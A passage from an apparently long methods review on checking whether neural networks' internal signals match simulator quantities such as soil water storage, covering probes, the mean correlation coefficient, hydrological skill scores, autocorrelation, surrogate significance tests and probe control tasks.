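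A comparison stricter than the row allows gives a correct model a bad score, while a looser one can't support the stronger claim. A linear probe recovers A equally well from the first row and from the linear mixture, so its success doesn't show that A has its own unit. If the network kept only the sum, no probe on its units can recover the separate quantities that were added.

Comparing distances avoids the problem of rotation, because rotating all the hidden states together leaves the distances between them unchanged. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) did this for a model of two balls, one moving freely and one controlled externally. They tested whether the hidden states for a pair of frames were further apart when a ball's positions were further apart. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the free ball and −0.0008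 for the controlled one. The controlled ball's position therefore had almost no effect on the overall distances, though a probe might still find it in a component too small to affect them.

### The mean correlation coefficient

When theory promises recovery up to order and scale, the usual score is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). It gives each of the d reference variables sᵢ a different unit h_π(i), where π is the assignment, and chooses the assignment with the highest average absolute correlation:

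MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(sᵢ, h_π(i))|

Suppose the absolute correlations are as follows.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Store A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Store B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Assigning unit 1 to A and unit 2 to B yields (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.50. The reverse assignment yields (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the MCC is 0.75. If each store took its best unit, both would take unit 1 and the average would be 0.80, which would hide that the two stores shared a unit. When the network has more units than the simulator has variables, *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) still assigns a different unit to each variable and leaves the remaining units unmatched. Without any reference, a researcher can compute the MCC between two trainings of the same model, as *ICE-BeeM* (2020) does, but that measures only whether the representation is stable across trainings.

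The MCC can be too high when the reference variables are correlated. Suppose two units hold A + B/2 and A/2 + B, where the stores A and B have equal variance. The MCC is 0.89 if the stores are uncorrelated. It rises to 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, which is plausible for two halves of a catchment under the same weather, even though the mixing hasn't changed. Joshi and colleagues prove a general version of this and recommend the R² of a probe (the share of the reference variable's variance that the probe explains) for correlated variables. They also find the MCC unreliable when the number of units exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples.

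The MCC can also understate how well a model's units capture the variables. In another test from the same paper, several units together determined each variable exactly, but none did so alone. The MCC fell to about 0.65 with ten units per variable.

### A real apparatus and its simulator

Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover the variables behind a set of observations without access to those variables' values. They mostly test their methods on synthetic data that satisfies the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical apparatus whose variables they controlled, then repeated the tests on a simulator of it.

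The apparatus is a light tunnel. A lamp at one end shines through two rotating polarizers towards a camera, and sensors along the way record light intensity, electric current and the polarizers' angles. The polarizers dim the light by a factor that follows the squared cosine of the angle between them, plus a small leakage. The reference values are the five numbers the experimenters set: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarizers.

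The camera images contain the settings. A small network trained on 5,000 labeled images recovered them from unseen images with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another. The three methods under test used no labels.

Contrastive learning compares ordinary data with data in which the experimenters have shifted one variable at a time. It reached an MCC of 0.285 on 60,000 real images and 0.891 on the simulator's images. The method also tries to recover which variables influence which, and it averaged 7.6 errors on real data and 2.0 on simulated data.

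**Multiview learning** takes different measurements of the same moment and is meant to keep only what they share. The images share the lamp's colours with the current and light sensors, and in the researchers' search over training settings, a non-linear probe typically recovered red, green and blue with an R² of about 0.81, 0.70 and 0.88. The R² for the angles was only about 0.38, even though that task looks easier, since the images share just one angle with each angle sensor and the sensor reading is nearly the angle itself. The part of the model that processed the images had not learned the angle, unlike the part that processed the sensor readings, although the same image network reached 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained it with labels. Using simulated data made no marked difference.

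The colour test also shows that correlations between settings can raise a probe's score. The current and light sensors in that test carry no direct information about the polarizers, so the method should have discarded both angles. The probe still predicted the second angle with an R² of about 0.64, well above its score when the method was meant to recover that angle. The experimenters had built correlations into the five settings, so the colours partly predicted the angle.

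**CITRIS**, the third method, assigns a group of units to each variable, using a time sequence and a record of which variable the experimenters changed at each step. The average R² for predicting a variable from its own group should be near 1, but it was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data. The highest R² from a wrong group should be near 0, but it was 0.620 on real data and 0.636 on simulated data.

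Gamella and colleagues simulated the sensors with equations from physics and the manufacturers' datasheets, fitting some parameters to calibration data. They simulated the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 real pictures, so that part of the simulator is not white-box. Both parts are deterministic, whereas the real lamp flickers and the real sensors add noise.

Contrastive learning worked on the simulator but failed on the apparatus, and Gamella and colleagues attribute this to the noise. Noise is the likely cause, but the simulated images also smooth away some fine reflections, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate its effect. Noise can't be the main reason the other two methods failed, because they failed without it too. Gamella and colleagues searched over training settings and ran preliminary tests on the original papers' synthetic data, but still could not say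 exactly why CITRIS failed.

The drop from 0.891 to 0.285 is the most important result for anyone planning a simulated-data check, because the simulated pictures look very much like the real ones. The researchers say that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but that passing would not show that it works elsewhere. *CausalVerse* (2025), a later benchmark, offers known variables in 24 more complicated simulated scenes, but it can't measure this kind of drop because it has no physical counterpart.

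### Lining up time, units and space

A correct match can look poor when the two series are offset in time. In the bucket, S(t) is the water at the start of day t, but an LSTM that has just read day t's rain may already hold the equivalent of S(t + 1). With random rain, a one-day offset reduces the correlation from 1 to 1 − k, which is 0.95 for a slow bucket (k = 0.05) and 0.50 for a fast one (k = 0.5).

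The right lag may also vary within a model. GraphCast reads the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Liu and colleagues compared the best cyclone feature in each layer with the cyclone's present state and its state six hours later. Features from early layers matched the present position and pressure pattern better, while those from deeper layers matched the later ones better. Comparing features only with the present state would have underrated the deeper layers.

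The best way to match units is to use a documented conversion. The light tunnel's first angle sensor gives a number from 0 to 1023, and at its standard voltage the angle in degrees is (reading − 507) × 720/1023, so a reading of 635 means about 90 degrees. A hidden state has no such formula, so a linear probe estimates a scale and an offset from the data. Fitting these hides certain errors. The offset removes the 40 mm of water that never drains, and the scale compensates for the network that carries half the store. The millimetres in a probe's output come from the simulator, so a good fit supports claims about timing and relative change but not about the amount of water in the ground.

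Liu and colleagues rescaled storm intensity and feature activation so that each ran from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest. A match then means that the feature was high in its own range when the storm was strong compared with other storms. One extreme storm or activation can shift the whole scale.

The simulator's quantity should be computed on the full grid and then averaged. Walrus reduces the 256-by-512 simulation grid to 32 by 32 patches, so a map of enstrophy has to be reduced in the same way. The order matters because enstrophy depends on the square of the local rotation. If half the points in a patch rotate at +1 and half at −1, squaring first and then averaging gives 1, but averaging first gives 0.

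### Keeping the fit away from the score

The rule against training a probe on the test data also applies to every other choice that uses the reference values, including λ, the best unit, the assignment in the MCC, the time lag, and the scale and offset. The researcher should fix all of these before looking at the test data.

People tend to forget that searches also need separate data for scoring, because picking a unit doesn't feel like training. Liu and colleagues trained their autoencoders on GraphCast states from 1979 to 2017, but selected and scored the leading cyclone features on the same storms, those of 2018 and 2019. Selection can hardly explain the result for feature 613, whose overlap of 0.512 was far ahead of the next best. In another of the five training runs, the top feature led by only 0.027, and a different year might well have produced a different top feature. Choosing the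 feature on the 2018 storms and scoring it on the 2019 storms would have resolved this doubt with no extra work.

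## Measuring how well the two agree

After the matching, a researcher has two series of numbers for the same days, the simulator's reference values and the model's values. Several measures can score their agreement, but each misses different errors, so the same two series can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

Suppose the simulator's store holds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 mm on five days, and the model's signal is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 mm. The signal rises whenever the store does, but only half as much, and it is 2 mm too low on average.

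### The measures, worked through on five days

Let xₜ be the reference on day t, yₜ the model's signal on that day, and n the number of days. Here the means x̄ and ȳ are 6 and 4, and the standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ are 2.83 and 1.41.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the points (xₜ, yₜ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

For the five days, r = 20/√(40 × 10) = 1. The formula subtracts both means and divides by both spreads, so r does not fall when a signal is too high or too low throughout, or when it swings too little or too much.

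The *Spearman rank correlation*, ρ, replaces each value with its rank and then applies the same formula. It is also 1 here. Changes that don't affect r don't affect ρ either, and ρ is also unaffected by any curve in the relation that preserves the order. For example, a signal of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 still has ρ = 1, but its r is 0.93.

Squaring the correlation gives r², which is again 1. Squaring also removes the sign, so a signal with its values reversed (10, 8, 6, 4, 2) gets the same perfect score.

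The *root-mean-square error* works with the differences themselves:

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ(yₜ − xₜ)²]

The differences are 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 mm, so the RMSE is √(30/5) = 2.45 mm. Errors in timing, spread and mean can all raise the RMSE, but its value doesn't show which kind occurred. Large errors also dominate because the differences are squared, and the last day alone contributes 16 of the 30. To compare quantities with different units, researchers divide the RMSE by a value in the same units. Dividing by σₓ gives 0.87, by the mean 0.41, and by the range 0.31. All three are called "normalised RMSE", so the result is hard to interpret unless the divisor is stated.

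The *Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency* compares the squared error with that of a constant guess at the reference mean:

NSE = 1 − Σ(yₜ − xₜ)² / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

This gives 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. NSE also equals 1 − (RMSE/σₓ)², so on the same data, two sets of predictions with the same RMSE have the same NSE. The *coefficient of determination*, R², has the same formula when applied to predictions for held-out data.

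Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, proposed a score that starts from the separate kinds of error, now known as the *Kling-Gupta efficiency*:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here α = σᵧ/σₓ compares the spreads and β = ȳ/x̄ compares the means. For the five days, α is 0.5 and β is 0.67, so KGE = 1 − √(0 + 0.25 + 0.11), or about 0.40.

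KGE needs a quantity with a true zero, because β is a ratio. A wall at 22 °C instead of 20 °C gives β = 1.10 in Celsius but 1.007 in kelvin. KGE also combines the timing of peaks and the shapes of the rise and recession in a single correlation term, though a hydrologist would want to see them separately.

Gupta and colleagues also split the mean squared error into three parts that add up:

MSE = 2σₓσᵧ(1 − r) + (σᵧ − σₓ)² + (ȳ − x̄)²

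In the example, the mean contributes 4 to the squared error (two thirds), the spread 2 (one third) and the timing 0. Very different combinations can produce the same total, so all three parts are worth reporting whichever overall score a study uses.

Their analysis also shows a flaw in NSE. If the means agree, NSE = 2αr − α², which is highest when α equals r. A signal with r = 0.8 gets an NSE of 0.60 if its spread is correct and 0.64 if its spread is 20% too small. KGE ranks the two in the opposite order, at 0.80 and 0.72. This matters for probes because a least-squares fit minimises squared error, which reduces the spread of its predictions in exactly this way on its training data, so it predicts values that are too dry for the wettest days and too wet for the driest.

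### Rescaling the signal afterwards

In the example, doubling the signal and subtracting 2 removes the error completely. The values 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and NSE rises from 0.25 to 1.

Like the scale and offset that a probe fits, this is harmless for claims about timing and relative change but not for claims about the amount of water. Another reason to allow it is that the reference may itself be little more than an index, in which case matching it to the millimetre would prove little. Koster, Guo and Dirmeyer (2008) argue that a land-surface model's soil moisture can in principle serve as an index of the true water content if observed weather drives the model and its physics is reasonably realistic. But Koster, Guo and colleagues (2009), in *On the Nature of Soil Moisture in Land Surface Models*, warn that the simulated value depends so heavily on the model that transferring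 it directly to another model can cause a fundamental inconsistency.

Rescaling a named variable in millimetres would remove the error that the comparison is meant to detect. The amount may also matter elsewhere in the model, because doubling a store S that feeds a flow of kS also doubles the flow.

Rescaling with a least-squares line always makes NSE exactly equal to r² on the days used for the fit, so if both are reported for those days, the second adds no evidence. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) attributes this equality to how least squares works on its training data. The equality does not hold for new cases, or even for the training data if the fit uses a ridge penalty.

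Suppose that a year later the signal is 2, 3 and 4 on three days when the simulator's values are 5, 7 and 9 mm. The old conversion gives 2, 4 and 6 mm, which is 3 mm too low each time. The correlation and r² are both still 1, but the held-out R² is 1 − 27/8, or about −2.4. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) defines the held-out version as a comparison with a baseline and notes that it has no lower bound. The baseline should be stated, because using the mean of the original five days instead of the mean of the three new ones changes −2.4 to −1.5.

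Two probes can have nearly the same correlation with the simulator's values but very different errors. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to three models that predict simulated scenes, including one in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block. For the dot's position, r was 0.974 for the probe on their own model and 0.977 for the probe on DINO-WM, a rival that uses a pretrained image network. The mean squared errors were 0.052 and 1.888, a 36-fold difference.

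For the rotation of a robot's gripper, the two measures rank the models differently. A linear probe on DINO-WM had r = 0.828 and an error of 3.317, while one on PLDM, another rival, had r = 0.056 and an error of 0.996. If the reference had a variance of 1, as the values suggest, the PLDM probe's error was about the same as a constant guess would give, and the DINO-WM probe's was much larger. Yet r was the better guide to what DINO-WM contained, since a non-linear probe on it reached r = 0.917 with an error of 0.167. The linear probe's output followed the rotation but had the wrong scale or offset.

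### A correlation is not a share of variance

When r = 0.84, the best straight-line fit accounts for r², or 71%, of the reference's variance, not 84% as people often assume. The remaining 29% corresponds to a typical error of √(1 − r²), or 0.54, times the reference's standard deviation. For a store with a standard deviation of 20 mm, that is an error of 11 mm.

The gap between a correlation and the share of variance it explains widens as the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. Kratzert and colleagues plotted only the correlations stronger than 0.5 between memory cells and simulator stores, and a cell at that threshold accounts for a quarter of the store's variance.

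### One score for many sites

A researcher with several catchments can score all the days together or score each catchment separately, and the two methods can give opposite answers. The example below covers three catchments over four days, with values in millimetres.

| Catchment | Reference | Signal | r | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 40, 60, 60, 40 | 40, 40, 60, 60 | 0 | −1 |
| Middling | 90, 110, 110, 90 | 90, 90, 110, 110 | 0 | −1 |
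| Wet | 140, 160, 160, 140 | 140, 140, 160, 160 | 0 | −1 |
| All twelve values pooled | | | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The signal shows which catchments are wetter but not when any of them gets wetter. The correlation across the three catchments is exactly 1 on every day, but the correlation over time is 0 in each catchment. Predicting a constant for each catchment, equal to its average store, would give a pooled NSE of 0.94, which is higher than the signal's. A network that receives soil type and slope as inputs could produce such constants without tracking water.

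An example of the opposite failure has perfect timing in every catchment but swaps the average levels of the wet one and the dry one. The correlation r is then 1 within each catchment, but the pooled r is −0.89. Fitting a separate conversion for each catchment removes the swap and raises the pooled NSE to 1. Agreement over time and agreement over space therefore need separate figures, the first calculated from each site's departures from its own mean and the second from the site averages.

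The time period used to calculate a correlation can mislead in the same way. Kratzert and colleagues calculated the correlation within each 365-day input sequence and averaged the results. Each correlation is relative to that sequence's own mean, so a memory cell that confused a wet year with a dry one would lower the average only slightly.

NSE can also be higher for a whole flow record than for any of its parts. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model scores 0.77 on one part of a record, 0.75 on the rest and 0.80 on the whole. This can happen because combining parts with different means increases the variance in the denominator. The NSE of the whole can't fall below that of the worst part. Klotz and colleagues relate the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in every subgroup reverses or vanishes in the combined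 data. In one arid basin, four individual years scored below zero although the full test period scored above 0.7.

Klotz and colleagues therefore tried dividing every year's error by the same variance, taken from the training period. Much of the apparent failure in the four years disappeared. The year that did worst on the new score, at −0.5, had an ordinary NSE above zero because its flow varied so much that even a bad simulation got a tolerable score. They don't propose the new score as a replacement, and for most comparisons across years the plain mean squared error is enough, since it doesn't divide by each year's variance.

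Summarizing many sites with one number can also mislead. If nine catchments have an NSE of 0.8 and a tenth has −20, the median is 0.8 and the mean is −1.28. The median hides the failure, and the mean makes nine good results look bad. Similarly, LandWM's median correlation with the soil sensors doesn't show how poor the match was at the worst sensors. Reporting the worst site and a low percentile alongside the median would show such failures and add only one line.

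### Ordinary days and extremes

Most days are unremarkable, so a score over all days mainly measures agreement on unremarkable days. Suppose soil water falls from 100 mm to 10 mm over ten evenly spaced values, and the signal matches it exactly down to 40 mm, then stays at 40 mm. Over all ten values, r is 0.96 and NSE is 0.83. But the signal is constant over the last four values and ends at four times the remaining water, so the r of 0.96 would badly mislead anyone who wanted to use the model for droughts.

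The obvious remedy is to score the extremes separately, preferably by their error in millimetres, which is easier to interpret than NSE. Dry days resemble one another, so their variance is small and even a modest error gives a bad NSE.

The choice of extreme days also affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues show this with simulated flow for the Pitten, an Austrian river. When they predicted the observed flow from the simulated flow, the slope was 0.96, so the simulation looked almost unbiased. Predicting the simulated flow from the observed flow, with the same points, gave a slope of 0.77, which means that the simulation fell well short on the days when the river was really high. A researcher who wants to know whether the model catches droughts should pick the days on which the reference is lowest. Picking the days on which the signal is lowest instead shows how often the signal's droughts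 are false alarms.

### Why no universal pass mark exists

In hydrology, Kratzert and colleagues call a river-flow NSE above 0.7 reasonably good. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) show in *Inherent benchmark or not?* that a model with a slightly negative KGE can still do better than always predicting the observed mean, which gives an NSE of 0 but a KGE of 1 − √2, about −0.41. Many studies nevertheless treat a KGE below zero as failure.

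They also added a constant to the measured flow of three rivers and scored the result as if it were a simulation.

| River | Constant error | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow | +39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| Variable flow | +40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Very variable flow | +97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

A model can have nearly the same percentage error in two rivers but get a terrible NSE in a steady river and an excellent one in a very variable river. If the passing scores are 0.5 for NSE and 0.3 for KGE, the model passes only on KGE in the steady river and only on NSE in the variable one. Knoben and colleagues use these thresholds as an illustration and say that setting thresholds this way is poor practice.

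Whether the agreement is good enough also depends on what the model is used for. The error in the very variable river is only 0.7 mm a day, which may not matter to someone who studies floods. Giving the spread term five times the weight of the others raises the river's KGE from 0.03 to 0.81. This weighting is reasonable for studying floods but a bad choice for calculating a water budget.

The baseline matters too. Gupta and colleagues note that comparison with the overall mean overstates skill when the quantity is strongly seasonal. Suppose that 90% of a store's variance is a regular yearly cycle. A calendar that gives the average for each date then has an NSE of 0.90 without using any weather. A *skill score* measures the improvement over such a baseline:

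skill = (model's score − baseline's score) / (1 − baseline's score)

If the baseline NSE is 0.90, a signal with an NSE of 0.92 has a skill of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. Skill scores should be reported with the original NSE values, because a skill of 0.5 over a baseline of 0.99 is an improvement of only 0.005.

A score against one target does not carry over to another. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, trained a linear model to imitate a neural network that predicts medical costs. The linear model had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.78 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network itself. Likewise, an R² of 0.92 against a simulator does not show that a signal would score 0.92 against measurements of the soil. Errors in the reference also limit the score that even a perfect signal could reach, and a high score can arise by chance when the data contain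 only a few independent wet and dry spells.

A defensible threshold is based on how the quantity will be used, and the researcher sets it before seeing the results. For an irrigation decision, the model's water store might need to be within 10 mm of the reference on the driest tenth of days in at least nine out of ten catchments.

### Which measure supports which claim

| Claim about the signal | Measure that supports it | Figures to report with it |
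|---|---|---|
| It moves in the same direction as the reference | Pearson r within each site, with its sign, for both the levels and the day-to-day changes | Median and worst site, and the r of a seasonal average |
| It has the same ordering | Spearman ρ, separately over time and across sites | A scatter plot, and the number of tied values |
| It gives the same physical amount | RMSE in physical units and NSE, with no conversion fitted to the reference | Mean error, ratio of spreads, r, and the source of the units |
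| It responds to extremes in the same way | Error in physical units, and the slope of the signal against the reference, on the reference's most extreme days | Number of separate events, the rule for choosing them, false alarms, and the same figures for ordinary days |

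## Ruling out chance, shared seasons and overpowerful probes

A network's signal can closely match the simulator's stored water even if the network doesn't represent stored water. Two slowly changing series may drift the same way by chance, two seasonal series will both follow the yearly cycle, and a flexible probe can reconstruct stored water from almost any weather record. To test for these problems, researchers run controls in which they remove the supposed link, repeat the comparison, and measure how much of the score remains.

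### Why slow series agree by accident

Yule (1926) plotted the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the English death rate from 1866 to 1911. Their correlation was about 0.95, which is significant by the ordinary test, but only because both were falling. Yule called such results "nonsense-correlations". According to *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016), he thought it absurd to look for even an indirect causal link, and suspected that the problem arose because the values were not a random series.

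The extreme case is a random walk, a running total of random steps. Each step stays in every later value, so a longer walk doesn't add independent values. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, derived the standard deviation of the correlation between two independent walks. It is about 0.49 and doesn't shrink as the walks get longer.

Changing the measure of agreement doesn't help much. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs of independent walks with 2,000 steps each. The Pearson correlation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value for 40% of the pairs, and the Spearman correlation did so for 37%. A standard Spearman test at the 5% level gave a significant result for about 95% of the pairs. Correlating the steps instead of the totals removed the problem, which is a good reason to report the correlation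 of day-to-day changes as well as the correlation of levels.

Soil water is less extreme because it drains. With random rain, the bucket keeps a fraction 1 − k of its departure from the average each day, so the effect of old storms gradually fades. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation between two independent series of this type settles around zero as the record grows. But this can take a surprisingly long record.

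### How many independent days a year contains

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent pairs that would leave as much room for chance as the real, autocorrelated series do. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace one of the earliest formulas for it to a 1935 paper by Bartlett:

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

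Here n is the number of days, and a and b are the lag-one autocorrelations, the correlation of each series with itself one day earlier. For unrelated series without autocorrelation, the variance of r is about 1/n. Autocorrelation multiplies this variance by 1 + 2(ab + a²b² + a³b³ + …), which sums to (1 + ab)/(1 − ab). Dividing n by that factor gives the formula. If either series has no autocorrelation, ab is 0 and the formula gives n.

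Take a year of daily values with a = b = 0.98, as in a bucket that loses 2% of its water a day. Then ab = 0.9604, and

n_eff = 365 × 0.0396/1.9604 ≈ 7.4

The year contains about 7 independent values, or one every seven weeks. A correlation therefore has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.10 if all 365 days were independent, so r = 0.6 is no longer significant. It would take about 600 days of data that varied equally slowly for r = 0.6 to be significant.

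The result is sensitive to a and b. If both are 0.97, the year has 11 independent values, and if both are 0.99, it has fewer than 4. n_eff is therefore a rough guide when a and b are estimated from a single year.

The formula also makes some assumptions:

- Each series is first-order autoregressive, so today's departure from the mean is a fixed fraction of yesterday's plus fresh noise.
- Each series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.
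- The series have no true correlation at any lag. The formula therefore suits a test of "no link" but not an error bar around a real correlation.

A more general version replaces the powers of ab with the product of the two autocorrelations at each lag. It drops the first assumption but keeps the other two.

Seasonal data break the first two assumptions. An autocorrelation of 0.98 a day decays to about 0.03 after six months, whereas a yearly cycle is exactly out of step with itself after six months and back in step after twelve. Two yearly sine waves that peak on the same date have a correlation of 1 over any number of years. Anyone estimating a and b should therefore first subtract the seasonal average from both series.

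Ignoring autocorrelation can produce many false findings. Afyouni and colleagues compared the activity of one brain region in one person with 114 regions in a different person. About 6 regions should pass a 5% significance test by chance, but 40 did. With the researchers' correction, which is more general than Bartlett's, 3 passed.

### Shuffles, shifts and surrogates

A permutation test gives a p-value without the formula. The researcher shuffles one series many times, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how many shuffles produce a correlation at least as strong as the original. If 4 of 999 do, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

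Shuffling individual days makes the test for stored water too easy to pass. It breaks the link between the two series but also destroys the slow rise and fall within one of them. A shuffled store jumps from full to nearly empty overnight, and a series like that seldom correlates strongly with anything. For the year of data above, shuffling would set the threshold near 0.10 instead of 0.75. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, prove for one measure of dependence that the shuffling test is almost certain to find a link between independent random walks if the walks are long enough. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which concerns brain recordings, points out that every way of permuting the data assumes something about what unrelated data look like, although people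 often describe permutation tests as free of assumptions.

A *surrogate* is an artificial series that keeps the slow behaviour of the original but loses its timing. The simplest type is the circular shift, which moves the end of the series to the start, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 3, 4, 1, 2. This preserves nearly all the day-to-day changes, but the join may put a day with full soil right next to a day with dry soil.

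A six-month shift compares winter with summer, so the real alignment stands out just because its seasons match. Shifting by whole years avoids this, but a ten-year record has only nine such shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. Reaching 0.05 requires a twenty-year record.

*Phase randomisation* splits a series into sine waves, shifts each wave in time by a random amount and adds them back together. Every wave keeps its strength, so the autocorrelation stays the same while the wet and dry spells move to other dates. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, say the method is valid for stationary data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Soil water that rises in a day and drains over weeks doesn't fit this description well. A refinement allows the values to be a distorted version of a Gaussian series,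 but the underlying series must still be Gaussian. Phase randomisation also shifts the yearly wave, so here too the seasonal cycle has to be removed first.

Yuan and Shou propose a stricter version of the time shift. They cut r points from both ends of one series so they can slide the other by up to r steps either way without joining its ends. They then count the alignments, including the true one, that correlate at least as strongly as the true one. If this count is B, they use B/(r + 1) as the p-value instead of B/(2r + 1), because neighbouring shifts are nearly copies of each other. With r = 19, the true alignment must correlate more strongly than all 38 others to be significant at 5%. They prove that this keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level if one series is stationary, while each of the other tests they tried had a rate above 5% on at least one stationary system.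 However, their test misses more real links in some cases. For a series with a fixed trend, they remove the trend, shift the remainder and add the trend back. The same approach should work for a fixed seasonal pattern.

Even a well-run surrogate test rules out only chance. A running total of rain should also pass, because the same storms drive both that total and the simulator's store, which makes the two series dependent.

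### The best of 22,528 features

The search through the fluid model Walrus has both problems, because the series change slowly and the number of candidates is very large. Its best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, against a threshold of 0.30.

Enstrophy is the squared local rate of rotation, summed over the whole area of the fluid. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's equations for their two-dimensional flow include no force that stirs the fluid, so viscosity can only reduce the total enstrophy. A feature that simply decreased by one at each time step would therefore have a rank correlation of 1 with enstrophy, higher than the actual top-ranked feature's.

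The threshold was the 99th percentile of the correlations from 100 random shuffles of the enstrophy values. If unrelated features behaved like shuffled data, about 1% of them, or 225 of 22,528, would pass. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald report that about 10% passed (a figure caption in the same paper gives 6%), and they conclude that enstrophy doesn't distinguish the features well. Part of the excess is probably due to the shuffling, which removed the trend from the enstrophy values. According to Xie and Zhu, 5% of pairs of independent random walks have a Spearman correlation above about 0.81 or below about -0.81. Enstrophy is not a random walk, but among 22,528 such pairs, more than 1,100 would have correlations that strong.

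The researchers also ranked the features by their correlation with a second quantity, apparently the rate at which enstrophy changes. The best correlation was 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found mixed evidence that features behave consistently across simulations. For the ten features that did best over all the simulations, two flows with different viscosity produced strikingly similar maps at time step 15. One feature was active in the same columns of fluid in both. The similarity didn't last into later steps, and a third simulation showed little pattern. They conclude that correlation with one physical quantity is not enough to identify the features that matter, and that claims about what such models have learned deserve caution. They can't say whether the inconsistency comes from Walrus or from their tools, since they examined only one layer through one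 autoencoder.

When a search picks the best of many candidates, the significance threshold must account for that selection. One option is to divide the significance level by the number of candidates. For 22,528 features, 5% becomes about 0.0002%, and reaching such a small p-value would take some 450,000 surrogates. Repeating the entire search on each surrogate and recording only the best score takes less computation, because a thousand surrogates are plenty. The best score on the real data must then beat 95% of the recorded scores. If the search also chooses a layer or time lag, each repeat should include that choice.

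### What each control removes

Probes need further controls, because a probe can do some of the work itself.

To measure what learning contributed, the researcher gives the same architecture random weights, feeds it the same weather and fits a new probe. The score will rarely be zero, because an LSTM with random weights still keeps an imprecise record of recent rain. The untrained video network in *RigidBench* also scored above chance, since its input already contained spatial structure. The researcher therefore judges the trained network by how far its score exceeds the untrained network's.

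The input-only baseline is a probe that reads the rain and temperature directly, without the network. It should get as much history as the network had, plus any facts about soil and slope. If it gets only today's weather, the probe on the network will do better simply because the network has a memory. The two probes will perform almost equally well whenever the store is easy to compute from the weather, as it is for the plain bucket.

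Training a probe on shuffled labels measures how well it can learn arbitrary patterns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a version of this test for language models. Their real task was to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. In the *control task*, each distinct word got a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

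| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on the real task are almost identical, but the large probe could learn nonsense labels nearly as well as grammatical ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help.

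For a river, the equivalent control gives each calendar date a random value that stays the same every year. A probe can then predict these values only by reading the date from the network. Another control shuffles the real values within a group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a probe that predicts which hidden states from a language model's reasoning will help it recover the right answer. States from earlier positions help more often, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control. For stored water, the researcher would swap whole years of values, which preserves the season and the slow changes within each year.

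Low selectivity can come from the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to the control score. In that study, one probe reached 74.5% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective. A network that represents words distinctly makes random labels for them easier to memorise. Similarly, a network that records the date clearly would help a probe learn random values for dates.

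Subtracting the average for each calendar date from both series, using averages from the training years, removes the shared season. Suppose two series have only a yearly cycle in common, and it makes up 90% of the variance in each. Their correlation is 0.90 before the subtraction and 0 after it. This control is a little harsh, because a network that gets the season right by modeling evaporation realistically loses credit for that too.

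The wrong-place control pairs the network's state for one catchment with the simulator's store for another, which removes what is specific to the catchment but keeps the regional weather. The test is more demanding with a neighbouring catchment than with a distant one, because the same storms cross neighbours. The wrong-time control shifts the store in time, preferably by a whole year, which keeps the season but removes that year's weather. Lees and colleagues used both kinds of control in their study of British rivers.

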